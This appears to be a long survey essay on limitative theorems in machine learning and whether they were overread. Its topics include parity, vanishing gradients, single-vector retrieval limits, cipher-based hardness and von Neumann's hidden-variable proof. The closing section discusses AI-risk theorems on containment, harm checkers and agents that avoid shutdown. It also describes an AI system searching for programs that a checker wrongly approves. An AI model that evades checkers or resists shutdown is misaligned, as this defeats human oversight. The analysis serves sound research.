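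Even a shrinking share need not lead to collapse. In Gerstgrasser's setup, the original data make up only 1 percent of the total by the hundredth generation, yet the error stays bounded. The revised paper allows for a vanishing share that still provides unlimited total correction. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, then, ignoring random errors, the remaining gap falls to 1/2 of the original, then 1/3, then 1/4, and approaches zero.

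The February version also argued that intelligence cannot grow in a closed loop, because processing data cannot add information about the outside world. But ability depends on computation as well as information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but a beginner who has just learned them still plays badly. Zenil and colleagues now make the related point that different search methods can make different parts of the same information usable when resources are limited.

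Training against an external checker avoids the closed loop. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of its programming problems. If it trains on all its attempts and imitates them perfectly, it will still solve 10 percent. If a set of tests first removes the failed attempts, the model trains on correct programs and can improve. DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly learned chess and Go from games against itself, with the rules determining who won.

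Zenil's February version accepted this for games and formal proofs, but one remark extended the impossibility to every domain without a formal, executable standard of truth, on the grounds that checkers there are imperfect. The theorem doesn't support that extension. If 10 of 100 attempted programs are correct and the tests wrongly pass 1 percent of the incorrect ones, about one bad program gets through, and 92 percent of the resulting training examples are right. The worry is reasonable, because a model can learn to produce wrong answers that pass the tests. Whether that outweighs the gains depends on the checker, which the theorem does not model.

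Web Directions describes the closed loop as a system nobody is building. In the revised paper, Zenil and colleagues write that two recent AI systems, Fable and Astra, are no longer purely statistical language models. This kind of training works best where answers are easy to check. Software can test a program or verify a proof, but no comparable test exists for which research is worth doing, so a model may improve much faster at mathematics than at choosing research questions.

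## Limitative results that held up in practice

Some limitative theorems have predicted failures that people then found in working systems. Four examples are training networks on parity, training recurrent networks on long sequences, searching documents with one vector per text, and learning functions built from ciphers. In document search, though, the theorem explains less of the failure than its discoverers thought. People can also read too much into these results, for instance by forgetting that a model that can't learn a function may be able to run a program that computes it.

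### Learning parity by gradient descent

Minsky and Papert's parity theorem does not apply to networks with a hidden layer, but gradient descent has a separate difficulty with parity. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked a random subset of the d input bits and labeled each string by whether that subset contained an odd or even number of 1s. They trained the network on random strings and their labels, without giving it the subset.

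Let h(x) be the label of string x, either 1 or −1, and let p(x) be the network's output. With a squared loss, the slope for a given weight is the average over all strings of

(p(x) − h(x)) g(x),

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Only the average of h(x)g(x) depends on the secret subset. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the labels for any two of them agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. It follows that the squares of the 2^d possible averages add up to the average of g(x)². If that is G², a typical subset changes the slope by only about G/2^(d/2).

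For 30 bits, the signal is G/32,768. Training estimates the slope from a batch of examples, and the random error of the estimate is roughly G divided by the square root of the batch size. The batch would need about a billion examples for the signal to be as large as the error. For 60 bits, the signal is about a billionth of G, which is less than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers.

The calculation makes no assumption about the architecture, so a larger network doesn't help. In the experiment with inputs of around 30 bits, a network with 10d hidden units, more than enough to compute any of these parities, did no better than chance after a reasonable amount of training.

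Even so, the result applies only to learners that use nothing but approximate averages over the data, which theorists call statistical-query learners. Michael Kearns proved in 1993 that no such learner can learn parity efficiently. This doesn't quite prove that gradient descent can't learn parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the subset from gradients on individual random inputs, and suggests that gradient descent itself could do this from carefully constructed starting weights.

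A learner that uses individual examples can find the subset easily. Each example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, whose unknowns record which bits are in the subset. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) note that for d bits, 2d random examples almost always determine the answer, and Gaussian elimination finds it in time proportional to d³. For 30 bits, that takes 60 examples and a fraction of a second.

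Recurrent networks easily learn parity, the task of reporting whether the number of 1s is odd or even, when it covers the whole string rather than a secret subset of digits. Transformers still struggle with it. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this using a function's sensitivity, the average number of digits that change the output when flipped one at a time. For strings of n digits, parity has sensitivity n, while reporting the first digit has sensitivity 1. The paper proves that if a transformer computes a function with sensitivity close to n, even tiny random changes to its weights substantially alter its answers on long enough inputs. Gradient descent therefore has to find a very small region of possible weights to learn parity.

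To test the theorem's prediction, researchers trained transformers on parity and three less sensitive functions, at lengths from 4 to 30 digits. For parity, the solutions became steadily more fragile as the strings got longer. For the other functions, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly grew. The theorem describes the solutions rather than the path training takes, so it does not prove that training must fail.

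The difficulty mostly disappears when a transformer writes down the running parity after each digit, because each new token then depends on only two others. Hahn and Rofin found little fragility with this method even at about 300 digits. A model that can run code can solve the problem even more easily with a one-line program that counts the 1s and checks whether the total is odd. It could also solve the version with a secret subset by writing a program for Gaussian elimination. The results are about what gradient descent can put into a network's weights, so they don't support the claim that an AI system can't work out parity.

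### Vanishing gradients

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and summarizes what it has read in a state h. At step t, it computes hₜ from the previous state hₜ₋₁ and the new item xₜ. To learn that the first item matters at step 100, gradient descent has to know how much h₁₀₀ changes when h₁ changes. If the state is a single number, the chain rule gives this as a product of 99 factors:

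∂h₁₀₀/∂h₁ = (∂h₁₀₀/∂h₉₉) × (∂h₉₉/∂h₉₈) × … × (∂h₂/∂h₁).

If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003, and the first item has almost no effect on training. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 12,500. As *Advances in Optimizing Recurrent Networks* (2012) explains, such a large gradient is accurate only for tiny steps, so an ordinary update can move the weights to much worse values. Developers can prevent this by capping the gradient's size, but enlarging a vanished gradient doesn't help, because the effects of recent items still far outweigh those of distant ones.

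With many units, each factor is a matrix. Let λ be the most that the recurrent weights can stretch any vector, and γ the steepest slope of the units' response curve. *Recent Advances in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) gives λ < 1/γ as a sufficient condition for the gradient to vanish. For the logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, γ is 1/4, so the gradient vanishes whenever λ is below 4.

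One might hope to choose weights that keep the factors close to 1. In 1994 Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi proved that this conflicts with storing information reliably. Take a single unit with

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ),

where tanh is a smooth curve from −1 to 1. Without input, the unit settles near 0.96 or −0.96, so it can remember one bit. Near either value, a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step, which protects the memory from noise. But the gradient measures the effect of a small disturbance, so it shrinks just as fast. After ten steps, it is about one 60-millionth of its original size.

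In the experiments, training succeeded less often as the sequences got longer. *Multi-Task Learning for Argumentation Mining* (2019) describes the general finding as a loss of efficiency when the relevant items are further apart. The problem appeared at sequence lengths that mattered in practice, and it still affects simple recurrent networks.

The solution was to change the architecture. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter, who had analyzed the problem independently, and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory (LSTM). In its now-standard form, an LSTM has a memory cell c that it updates by

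cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜzₜ,

where zₜ is new information and the "gates" fₜ and iₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step. Along the direct route through the cell, each factor in the product is simply fₜ. If fₜ is 0.999, about 37 percent of the gradient is left after 1,000 steps. The cell can also keep noise out by setting iₜ close to 0, so it doesn't need to shrink disturbances once they are in. The 1994 theorem assumes that the memory does shrink them, so it doesn't apply.

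Transformers avoid the long product differently, by using attention to connect distant positions directly. The number of layers the gradient passes through between two positions therefore doesn't depend on how far apart they are. The product over layers could also vanish, which is one reason transformers add each layer's input to its output.

Neither design refutes the theorem. An LSTM whose fₜ stays at 0.9 loses its gradient as fast as the simple network in the first calculation. But it would have been wrong to conclude in 1994 that neural networks could never learn long-range dependencies.

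### One vector per document

Many search systems turn each document and each query into a list of d numbers, called an embedding. The system scores a document by taking the dot product of its embedding and the query's, then returns the k documents with the highest scores. It can compute the document embeddings in advance, which makes searching fast.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a limit on d. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that, for every set of k documents out of n, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. Then

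d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof compares volumes:

1. Take two queries that return different sets. One ranks some document above another by at least 2γ, and the other query ranks them the opposite way by at least 2γ.
2. Two queries that disagree this much must be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around the C(n, k) queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
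4. Volume in d dimensions grows with the dth power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit.

For γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, the bound requires at least this many dimensions:

| Documents | Any 2 of them | Any 100 | Any 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 809 | 7,137 |

Large search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research models use about 4,096. A system that had to return any possible set of 1,000 documents would therefore need more dimensions than most systems have.

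Weller and colleagues also built a dataset, LIMIT, to test working models. It has 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes quokkas?" Each query has exactly two correct profiles, and the queries cover nearly every pair from a group of 46. *Retrieval Faces Hard Limits* gives the share of correct profiles that each system found in its top 100 results:

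| System | Method | Correct profiles found |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | keyword matching | nearly 90% |
| ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 65% |
| Promptriever | one vector per text | 19% |
| GritLM | one vector per text | 16% |
| Gemini Embeddings | one vector per text | about 10% |

These are poor results for such simple questions. Even when the collection contained only the 46 relevant profiles, the best single-vector model found fewer than 60 percent of the correct profiles in its top two results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every query correctly when it was given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries together.

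Weller and colleagues concluded that single-vector models are "fundamentally limited by their embedding dimension." The theorem implies such a limit but doesn't explain the models' scores. The bound requires only nine dimensions to return any two of 50,000 documents with γ = 0.1, and the models had at least 1,024.

S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, pointed out that five dimensions are enough for LIMIT if γ can be as small as necessary. Number the profiles from 1 to 50,000, and suppose that profiles 3 and 7 are correct. The polynomial

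−(x − 2.5)(x − 3.5)(x − 6.5)(x − 7.5)

is positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. Its five coefficients can serve as the query's embedding, and (1, x, x², x³, x⁴) as the embedding of profile x. This is no use in practice, since the gap between right and wrong answers could be as small as about 10⁻²⁰ after scaling the embeddings to length 1.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that k log(n/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, are necessary and sufficient to get close to the largest possible gap. This requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, n, which helps explain why about 1,000 dimensions can work for billions of documents.

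Experiments by Bangachev and colleagues also weaken another piece of Weller's evidence. Weller's team had adjusted the embeddings directly, without a language model, and extrapolated that 1,024 dimensions could handle every pair of documents only in collections of up to about 4 million. Bangachev's team found that training with a different loss succeeds in far fewer dimensions, so the estimate depends partly on the training method.

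Wikum and colleagues separated the two explanations most directly by keeping the document embeddings fixed and using the known answers to calculate a good embedding for each query. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these query embeddings retrieved at least 95 percent of the correct documents, while trained models rarely retrieved more than half. On LIMIT, one fine-tuned model learned its training queries perfectly but retrieved only 7 percent of the correct profiles for new ones. This is a failure of generalization rather than expressivity, though Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a better training method might reduce it.

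S and colleagues fine-tuned another model and raised its success rate on LIMIT, measured in the top ten results, from about 1 to 40 percent. But a model that had learned only which 46 profiles are ever correct, and picked ten of them at random, would score 22 percent. Fine-tuning also made the model much worse at ordinary web search questions.

*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger theorem about single vectors. It constructs search tasks for which single embeddings must be exponentially large, while sets of several vectors per text need only polynomial size. On the paper's benchmark, single-vector models did badly and improved only slightly with fine-tuning, whereas multi-vector models improved substantially.

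Under Weller's bound, growing a collection from a million documents to 10 billion less than doubles the embedding dimensions required to return any 100 of them, so the bound does not show that embeddings fail on large collections. It also does not cover a system that uses embeddings to find a few hundred candidates and then has a language model read them.

### Functions that nobody can learn from examples

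In 1989 Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used cryptography to prove that some simple functions are infeasible to learn. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An attacker encrypts many random bits with the public key. This produces as many training examples as she likes, each consisting of an encrypted message labeled with the original bit.
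2. Suppose that an efficient learner, trained on these examples, can predict the labels of new messages noticeably better than chance.
3. The attacker can then partly decrypt messages without the private key, so the encryption is not secure.
4. But a small circuit with the private key built in computes every label correctly.
5. So if the encryption is secure, no efficient learner succeeds on every function that such small circuits compute.

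The learner can output any kind of program, so unlike Blum and Rivest's theorem, this one can't be avoided by training a larger network.

Pseudorandom functions give an even simpler argument. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are coin tosses. Suppose a learner trains on some of its yes-or-no outputs and then predicts 10,000 new ones. If the outputs were coin tosses, any learner would get about 5,000 right and almost never more than 5,200. An efficient learner that reliably got 5,500 right would therefore distinguish the function from coin tosses, which contradicts the definition. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reviews how theorists build such functions from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard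 to reverse on random inputs.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. But people test the assumption constantly. AES, a cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, is supposed to behave like a pseudorandom function when its key is secret. Cryptographers have attacked it since before it became a US standard in 2001, and no practical method of predicting its outputs from examples is publicly known.

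*Information Loss Is All You Need* (November 2026) extends these results. It derives pseudorandomness within TC⁰, the circuit class that bounds what a transformer can compute in a single pass, from the worst-case hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If those problems are hard, some functions that very shallow circuits can compute are infeasible to learn.

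*The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron*, from October, considers a single threshold unit that writes a chain of thought, one bit at a time. Such a unit can carry out any polynomial-time computation. So if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can learn all such units from inputs and final answers alone. This limit on learning depends on hiding the intermediate steps. If the training data include the steps, each written bit is an ordinary example for one threshold unit, and linear programming can find weights that fit.

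Zhao cautions that hardness theorems of this kind show only that some assumption about the data is necessary, not that practical networks can't be learned. Photographs and sentences do not come with encrypted labels. The theorems also don't rule out an AI system using a cipher, since a system that has the key can run the standard AES program and compute every output correctly.

### Why the predictions held

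The parity and vanishing-gradient results could be applied to real machines with few extra assumptions, because they describe methods that developers were using. Developers trained networks with gradients estimated from batches of examples, and they built recurrent networks that had to hold information over many steps.

Typical instances of these tasks were also hard. The parity calculation applies to nearly every secret subset, and a cipher's security applies to nearly every key, whereas Blum and Rivest proved only that some training sets are hard. The calculations also gave specific sizes, so researchers could look for trouble at 30 bits or a few dozen time steps.

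Testing mattered most for embeddings. LIMIT confirmed that single-vector models fail on some very simple searches, but the dimension bound had not predicted that failure when each query had two correct documents. Only the later experiments, which gave the models ideal queries, showed that training was the larger problem.

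## Recurring gaps between the theorems and the conclusions

Unlike those predictions, the conclusions in the other cases depended on premises that turned out to be false or unsupported. The same few gaps recur. Physicists have argued for decades over a similar gap in a proof from 1932.

### Seven gaps

- The actual system is outside the class that the theorem covers, or violates its assumptions. Minsky and Papert's main theorems concern machines with one layer of adjustable weights, but people applied them to networks with several.
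- The theorem concerns the worst case, or an average over all conceivable cases, while the conclusion concerns typical ones. Van Rooij and colleagues proved that every efficient learner fails on some source of examples, but not that human behavior is such a source.
- Someone treats a vacuous upper bound as a lower bound. A guarantee that a network's training and test errors differ by at most 118 percentage points does not predict a large difference.
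- The theorem requires exact success, or success at every input length, when people need only adequate success. Gold's learner must settle on exactly the right language, whereas a child needs only to get close enough.
- The conclusion confuses what a machine can compute with what training can find. Weller and colleagues blamed the number of dimensions for search failures that came mostly from training. In the other direction, Quanta Magazine combined GPT-3's failure to learn long multiplication with theorems about what transformers can compute, although those theorems don't rule out multiplication.
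- The theorem concerns a machine on its own, and the conclusion concerns one with memory, tools or a checker. The limits on a single pass through a transformer don't apply to a model that writes down intermediate results.
- The limit may apply to people too. Xu and colleagues' theorem about hallucination covers every computable system, which includes people if human thought is computable.

With the last gap, unlike the others, the conclusion about machines may still be true, but it gives no reason to think that people do better.

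The table marks the gaps that mattered most in each case. Some of the marks are debatable.

| Theorem, and the conclusion people drew | Outside the class | Worst or average case | Vacuous bound | Exact success | Computing or learning | Machine alone | May apply to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptrons: neural networks are a dead end | ✓ | | | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Gödel: no machine can match a mind | ✓ | | | | | | ✓ |
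| Gold: syntax can't be learned from statistics | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Curse of dimensionality: vision needs hand-designed solutions | | ✓ | | | | | |
| Capacity bounds: very large networks overfit | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| No free lunch: general intelligence is impossible | | ✓ | | | | | ✓ |
| Three-node training: training networks is intractable | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| AI-by-Learning: human-like AI is infeasible | | ✓ | | | | | |
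| Transformer depth: language models can't reason | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Compounding errors: long answers are doomed | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | |
| Computation per token: agents fail at hard tasks | | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Diagonalization: hallucination is inevitable | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Model collapse: AI can't improve itself | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | |
| Embedding dimension: why single-vector search failed | | | | | ✓ | | |

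Half of the cases involve the worst case or an average over all possibilities. Nearly all of these are about learning from examples, where theorists prove results for all data of some broad kind because nobody has a mathematical definition of a photograph or an English conversation. The gap that arises when a theorem covers only a machine on its own appears only in the cases about language models, which developers routinely connect to other software.

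### Guerzhoy's taxonomy

Identifying the kind of claim an argument makes can make some of these gaps easier to spot. Guerzhoy sorts arguments against language models by whether their claims concern computability, intractability, learnability or representation. He divides the first two types into definite claims, which need a proof, and claims that something "may be" so, which are conjectures.

Sorting the arguments takes some interpretation. Guerzhoy usually treats the claim that a language model can't produce a certain output as a claim about what the model can represent. He usually treats the claim that a model lacks some mechanism as one about learnability, because large enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. LeCun's complaint that language models have no model of the world is therefore about learnability. The "stochastic parrots" argument of Emily Bender and colleagues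 is about representation, since it compares language models to much simpler ones that repeat likely sequences of words.

Minsky and Papert's argument makes a correct claim about what single-layer perceptrons can represent. It can also be read more broadly, as claiming that even multilayer networks can't tractably handle more complex functions at available sizes. The theorems support only the first claim, so anyone who cites them for the second is treating a result about representation as a result about intractability.

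People can also be unclear about which type of argument they are making. In 2020 Bender and Alexander Koller observed that GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM." GPT-3 could do such sums the same year. Guerzhoy classifies their argument as a claim about learnability, but suspects that it came from an intuition about representation, that a language model produces digits more or less arbitrarily.

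The taxonomy also helps show when tools matter. A calculator can make up for what a model can't represent or hasn't learned, but no ordinary program can help with an uncomputable task. Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments he can state formally are far from proven, usually because cognitive science isn't developed enough or because worst-case results don't settle the average case.

Claims about "reasoning" are especially hard to connect to a theorem, because the theorems are about functions, circuits and numbers of steps. A conclusion about reasoning needs a further premise about which of these reasoning requires. Such claims also often assume that a system either can reason or can't, so that failure on a large enough puzzle proves that success on smaller ones was an illusion. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi without a slip, so by that standard few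 people can reason. A stronger argument for a lasting limit would also explain how the limit is consistent with what the models already do well, and why more training, longer answers or tools would not remove it.

### Von Neumann's proof and Bell's criticism

Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for the results of many measurements. Some physicists hoped that "hidden variables", properties missing from the theory, determined each result. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule this out. In 1963 two physicists still described it as an "early and rather decisive answer."

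Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, traced the problem to an assumption von Neumann made about averages. Some pairs of quantities can't be measured together. Quantum mechanics still defines their sum, but measuring it takes a separate experiment. In the theory, the average of the sum equals the sum of the two averages. Von Neumann required this to hold even in a hypothetical state where hidden variables fix every result. In such a state, each quantity has one definite value, which is also its average, so the values themselves would have to add in the same way.

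In suitable units, an electron's spin along the x-axis is always 1 or −1, and so is its spin along the y-axis. The quantity that quantum mechanics defines as their sum is always √2 or −√2, about 1.41 or −1.41. Adding two values of 1 or −1 gives 2, 0 or −2, so the two spin values can't add up to the value of that quantity.

But hidden variables need only reproduce the averages. Suppose the electrons in a beam have spins pointing halfway between the x and y axes. A measurement along x gives 1 about 85 percent of the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.71. The same is true along y, and a measurement of the sum always gives 1.41. The averages add up correctly even if the values don't add up for any single electron. Bell built a simple hidden-variable model of this kind that reproduces all the quantum predictions for the spin of one electron. David Bohm had already published a much fuller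 theory in 1952, in which particles always have definite positions.

Bell concluded that von Neumann's formal proof "does not justify his informal conclusion." The philosopher Grete Hermann had made essentially the same objection in 1935, but few physicists noticed.

Bub (2010) disputes this verdict in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, arguing that von Neumann proved something narrower and more interesting. Quantum mechanics represents each physical quantity by a mathematical object called an operator, and the proof excludes hidden-variable theories in which those operators describe properties that particles already have. Bohm's theory is not of this kind. In one of Bohm's examples, a particle in a box is at rest, but a measurement of its momentum gives a nonzero result because the measurement sets the particle moving. On Bub's reading, the rule about averages defines the sum of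 two quantities that can't be measured together, so it can't be a mistaken assumption.

Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees with Bub and adds that von Neumann never claimed to exclude all hidden variables. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, agree with Bell and Hermann. They point out that another of von Neumann's four assumptions already defines the sum, so the rule about averages is a real assumption, and the obvious one to drop. *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021) agrees with Bub and Dieks.

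The two sides agree that the mathematics is correct and that it doesn't exclude Bohm's theory. They disagree about whether von Neumann drew too strong a conclusion from his theorem, and each side can quote his book in support. In the introduction, he says only that hidden variables conflict with certain basic postulates of quantum mechanics. After the proof, he says that the present theory "would have to be objectively false" for a nonstatistical description to be possible. Whichever reading is right, people who thought the proof settled the whole question of hidden variables were mistaken.

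In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) compares this episode with the reception of Gödel's second theorem, which he thinks was also overread, and he blames von Neumann. The theorem shows that arithmetic can't prove one particular formula expressing its consistency. Artemov argues that this formula is stronger than the original idea of consistency, which was that no actual finite derivation ends in a contradiction. He describes a method that takes any derivation and produces a proof that it doesn't end in a contradiction, and arithmetic can prove that the method always works. He concludes that arithmetic can prove its own consistency, which would also undermine the arguments of Lucas and Penrose.

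Artemov's conclusion that arithmetic can prove its own consistency is disputable. Arithmetic can prove that, for each derivation, there is a proof that it does not end in a contradiction. But concluding from this that no derivation ends in a contradiction requires trusting what arithmetic proves, and a consistency proof was supposed to justify that trust. The objections to Lucas and Penrose don't depend on Artemov being right.

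### How the cases differ

The people who proved the theorems were often more careful than their readers. Gold, Merrill and Sabharwal, and Kalai and Vempala all qualified what their theorems implied. But van Rooij and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, and the Sikkas each presented a theorem or formal argument and, in the same paper, drew a conclusion that went beyond what it supported. Reading the original paper's caveats would therefore prevent only some of these mistakes.

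In several cases, a guess gained authority from the mathematics around it. Minsky and Papert called their judgment about multilayer networks intuitive, but it appeared in a book full of correct theorems. Geman and colleagues' pessimism about vision followed a sound analysis of convergence rates, but it also depended on a few small experiments. LeCun's formula is exact, but the forecast he drew from it depends on an error rate he had not measured.

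Ways of avoiding a limit vary in how much work they take and how serious their drawbacks are. Adding a hidden unit to a perceptron was easy, but finding a practical way to train the resulting network took years. Chain of thought uses extra tokens, and a model that avoids false statements by declining to answer is less useful. A machine that escapes Gödel's theorem by making mistakes and correcting them can't generally determine which of its current conclusions are final. Bohm's theory has the drawback that the setting of one piece of apparatus can affect the result at another, however far away.

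It is harder to establish how much harm the overreadings did. Dardashti says that von Neumann's proof stopped a whole research program until Bell's paper, while Dieks argues that leading physicists on both sides understood the proof's limits in the 1950s. Popular accounts of both von Neumann's proof and *Perceptrons* exaggerate the effect of a single work, although each work probably discouraged some people. The recent headlines about inevitable hallucinations seem to have done less harm.

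### Finding the assumption to drop

A limitative theorem can also guide research by showing which assumptions researchers would have to give up to reach a goal. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) includes this in its definition of a no-go theorem.

Dardashti says one can respond to a no-go theorem by giving up the goal, a physical assumption, the mathematics used to represent it, or the general framework of the proof. He thinks people neglect the mathematics, even though experiments give little direct support for one mathematical structure over another. In 1981, for example, Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that particles such as neutrinos can't be simulated on a lattice, a grid of points that represents space and time. About a decade later, physicists got around this by giving the lattice an extra dimension. Dardashti therefore suggests treating a no-go theorem, at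 first, as a "go theorem" that shows possible ways forward.

Researchers on learning have used limits to find an assumption or goal to change. The LSTM's design drops the assumption that a reliable memory must shrink every disturbance. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's assumption of arbitrary texts but changed the goal from identifying a language to generating sentences in it. Not every workaround starts from the theorem, though, since the groups that got around Coleman and Mandula's theorem had other aims.

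Bell's own work is the best example of this constructive use, because his criticism of a weak impossibility argument led him to a much stronger one. After showing that von Neumann's assumption about averages was unnecessary, he asked whether every hidden-variable theory must allow distant influences, as Bohm's does. He proposed looking for impossibility proofs that replaced the arbitrary assumption with locality, the condition that distant systems don't affect each other. By the time the paper appeared, he had found one, now known as Bell's theorem.

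Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that results such as Bell's theorem are not no-go theorems by themselves, and that some lose their force when the question is what people can build to reproduce quantum statistics. A computer simulating a Bell experiment can pass a message between the simulated detectors, whereas a local theory of nature can't let one detector influence a distant one.

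Dardashti notes that so many no-go theorems in physics have been circumvented that one might expect the same of current ones. But his examples are mostly theorems that were circumvented, and some limits on learning, such as those based on secure ciphers, can't be circumvented in the same way.

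## Theorems about AI risk read in the light of these cases

Some recent theorems are about the dangers of AI rather than its abilities. They prove that no program can check every other program for harm, that an accurate system that people trust can't match human reasoning on every problem, and that under most ways of assigning rewards, an agent does best by avoiding shutdown. People have used the first two results to argue that nobody can make advanced AI safe, and the third to argue that it will try to take power. The theorems are correct, but these conclusions have several of the same gaps as the earlier cases. An AI system might try to get past its overseers, though, which would make worst-case results more relevant here than they are to recognizing photographs.

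### Checking every program for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. This requires a checker that can tell whether a program will cause harm when it runs on a given input. They prove that no checker can do this for every program and input:

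1. Suppose that such a checker exists.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then carries out some harmful act.
3. The new program harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise never reaches the harmful act.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. But Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I, so the checker doesn't exist.

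To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues assume that it must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that "total containment" is impossible in principle. Their earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), left out the word "total". The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, made an even stronger claim.

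The theorem means that every checker fails on some programs, not that some program defeats every checker. For any one program and input, either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is right, though nobody may know which. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes a similar point. Engineers want to know how particular programs behave, and they can often find out. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and researchers have proved that a whole operating system correctly implements its specification.

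One of Alfonseca's examples illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols possible for its number of internal states before stopping. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. The paper reports that the best known machine with five states runs for 47,176,870 steps, and that nobody had managed to prove that about 40 others never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case, with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops. The general problem is still undecidable, so larger machines will keep requiring new methods.

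A checker can also be cautious. Suppose it runs each program in a sealed simulation for up to a million steps, approves those that finish without doing harm, and rejects those that do harm or are still running. If the simulation is accurate, this checker never approves a harmful program. It errs only by rejecting harmless ones, such as those that need two million steps. Any cautious checker that always gives an answer must make infinitely many such mistakes, because a finite number could be listed and corrected to make the checker perfect, which is impossible. A developer can often rewrite a rejected program to make it easier to check.

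*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building safety into the design. The paper treats alignment as a property of a model's outputs given its inputs, and accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model has it. But developers can construct infinitely many aligned systems from a finite set of operations that they have proved to be aligned. Similarly, if every operation in a robot's control program keeps its arm below a certain speed, so does any sequence of those operations.

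Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that the system always stops. This removes the obstacle in Alfonseca's proof, since simulating such a program to the end would show what it does. The guarantee doesn't prevent harm by itself, because a system can do harm before it stops. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has formally defined harm to people, so it is unclear what developers would have to prove about each operation. Alfonseca's proof assumes such a definition, so this difficulty is separate from undecidability.

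Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to formal verification and replied that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would have to deal with problems such as epidemics and poverty. This is a reasonable practical worry. AI agents already write and run new programs, so a proof completed before release may have to cover programs that don't exist yet. CSER suggests that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. An AI could also submit each new program to a cautious checker before running it. Either restriction would make the AI less useful, which some developers may not accept.

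The 2021 paper concedes that approximate checkers can help, and says that at best they will have an arbitrarily small error rate. It also observes that people run phone apps every day without proof that they won't start a nuclear war. But an error rate is an average over some collection of programs. An AI system trying to get a harmful program approved will look for one that the checker gets wrong, so a low average gives little assurance. This is the best defense of the paper's pessimism. It is a strong argument against checkers that are usually right, but a much weaker one against cautious checkers, because a truly cautious checker never approves a harmful program.

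### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three properties in the title. They define these properties for a system that may either answer a question or abstain:

- The system is accurate if, for every instance of its task, it either answers correctly or abstains. If it uses randomness, any answer that it gives with nonzero probability must be correct.
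- A group of people trusts the system if every member of the group assumes that it is accurate.
- It is a human-level reasoning system if, for every instance to which a human has a provably correct solution, it can also solve the instance with some nonzero probability.

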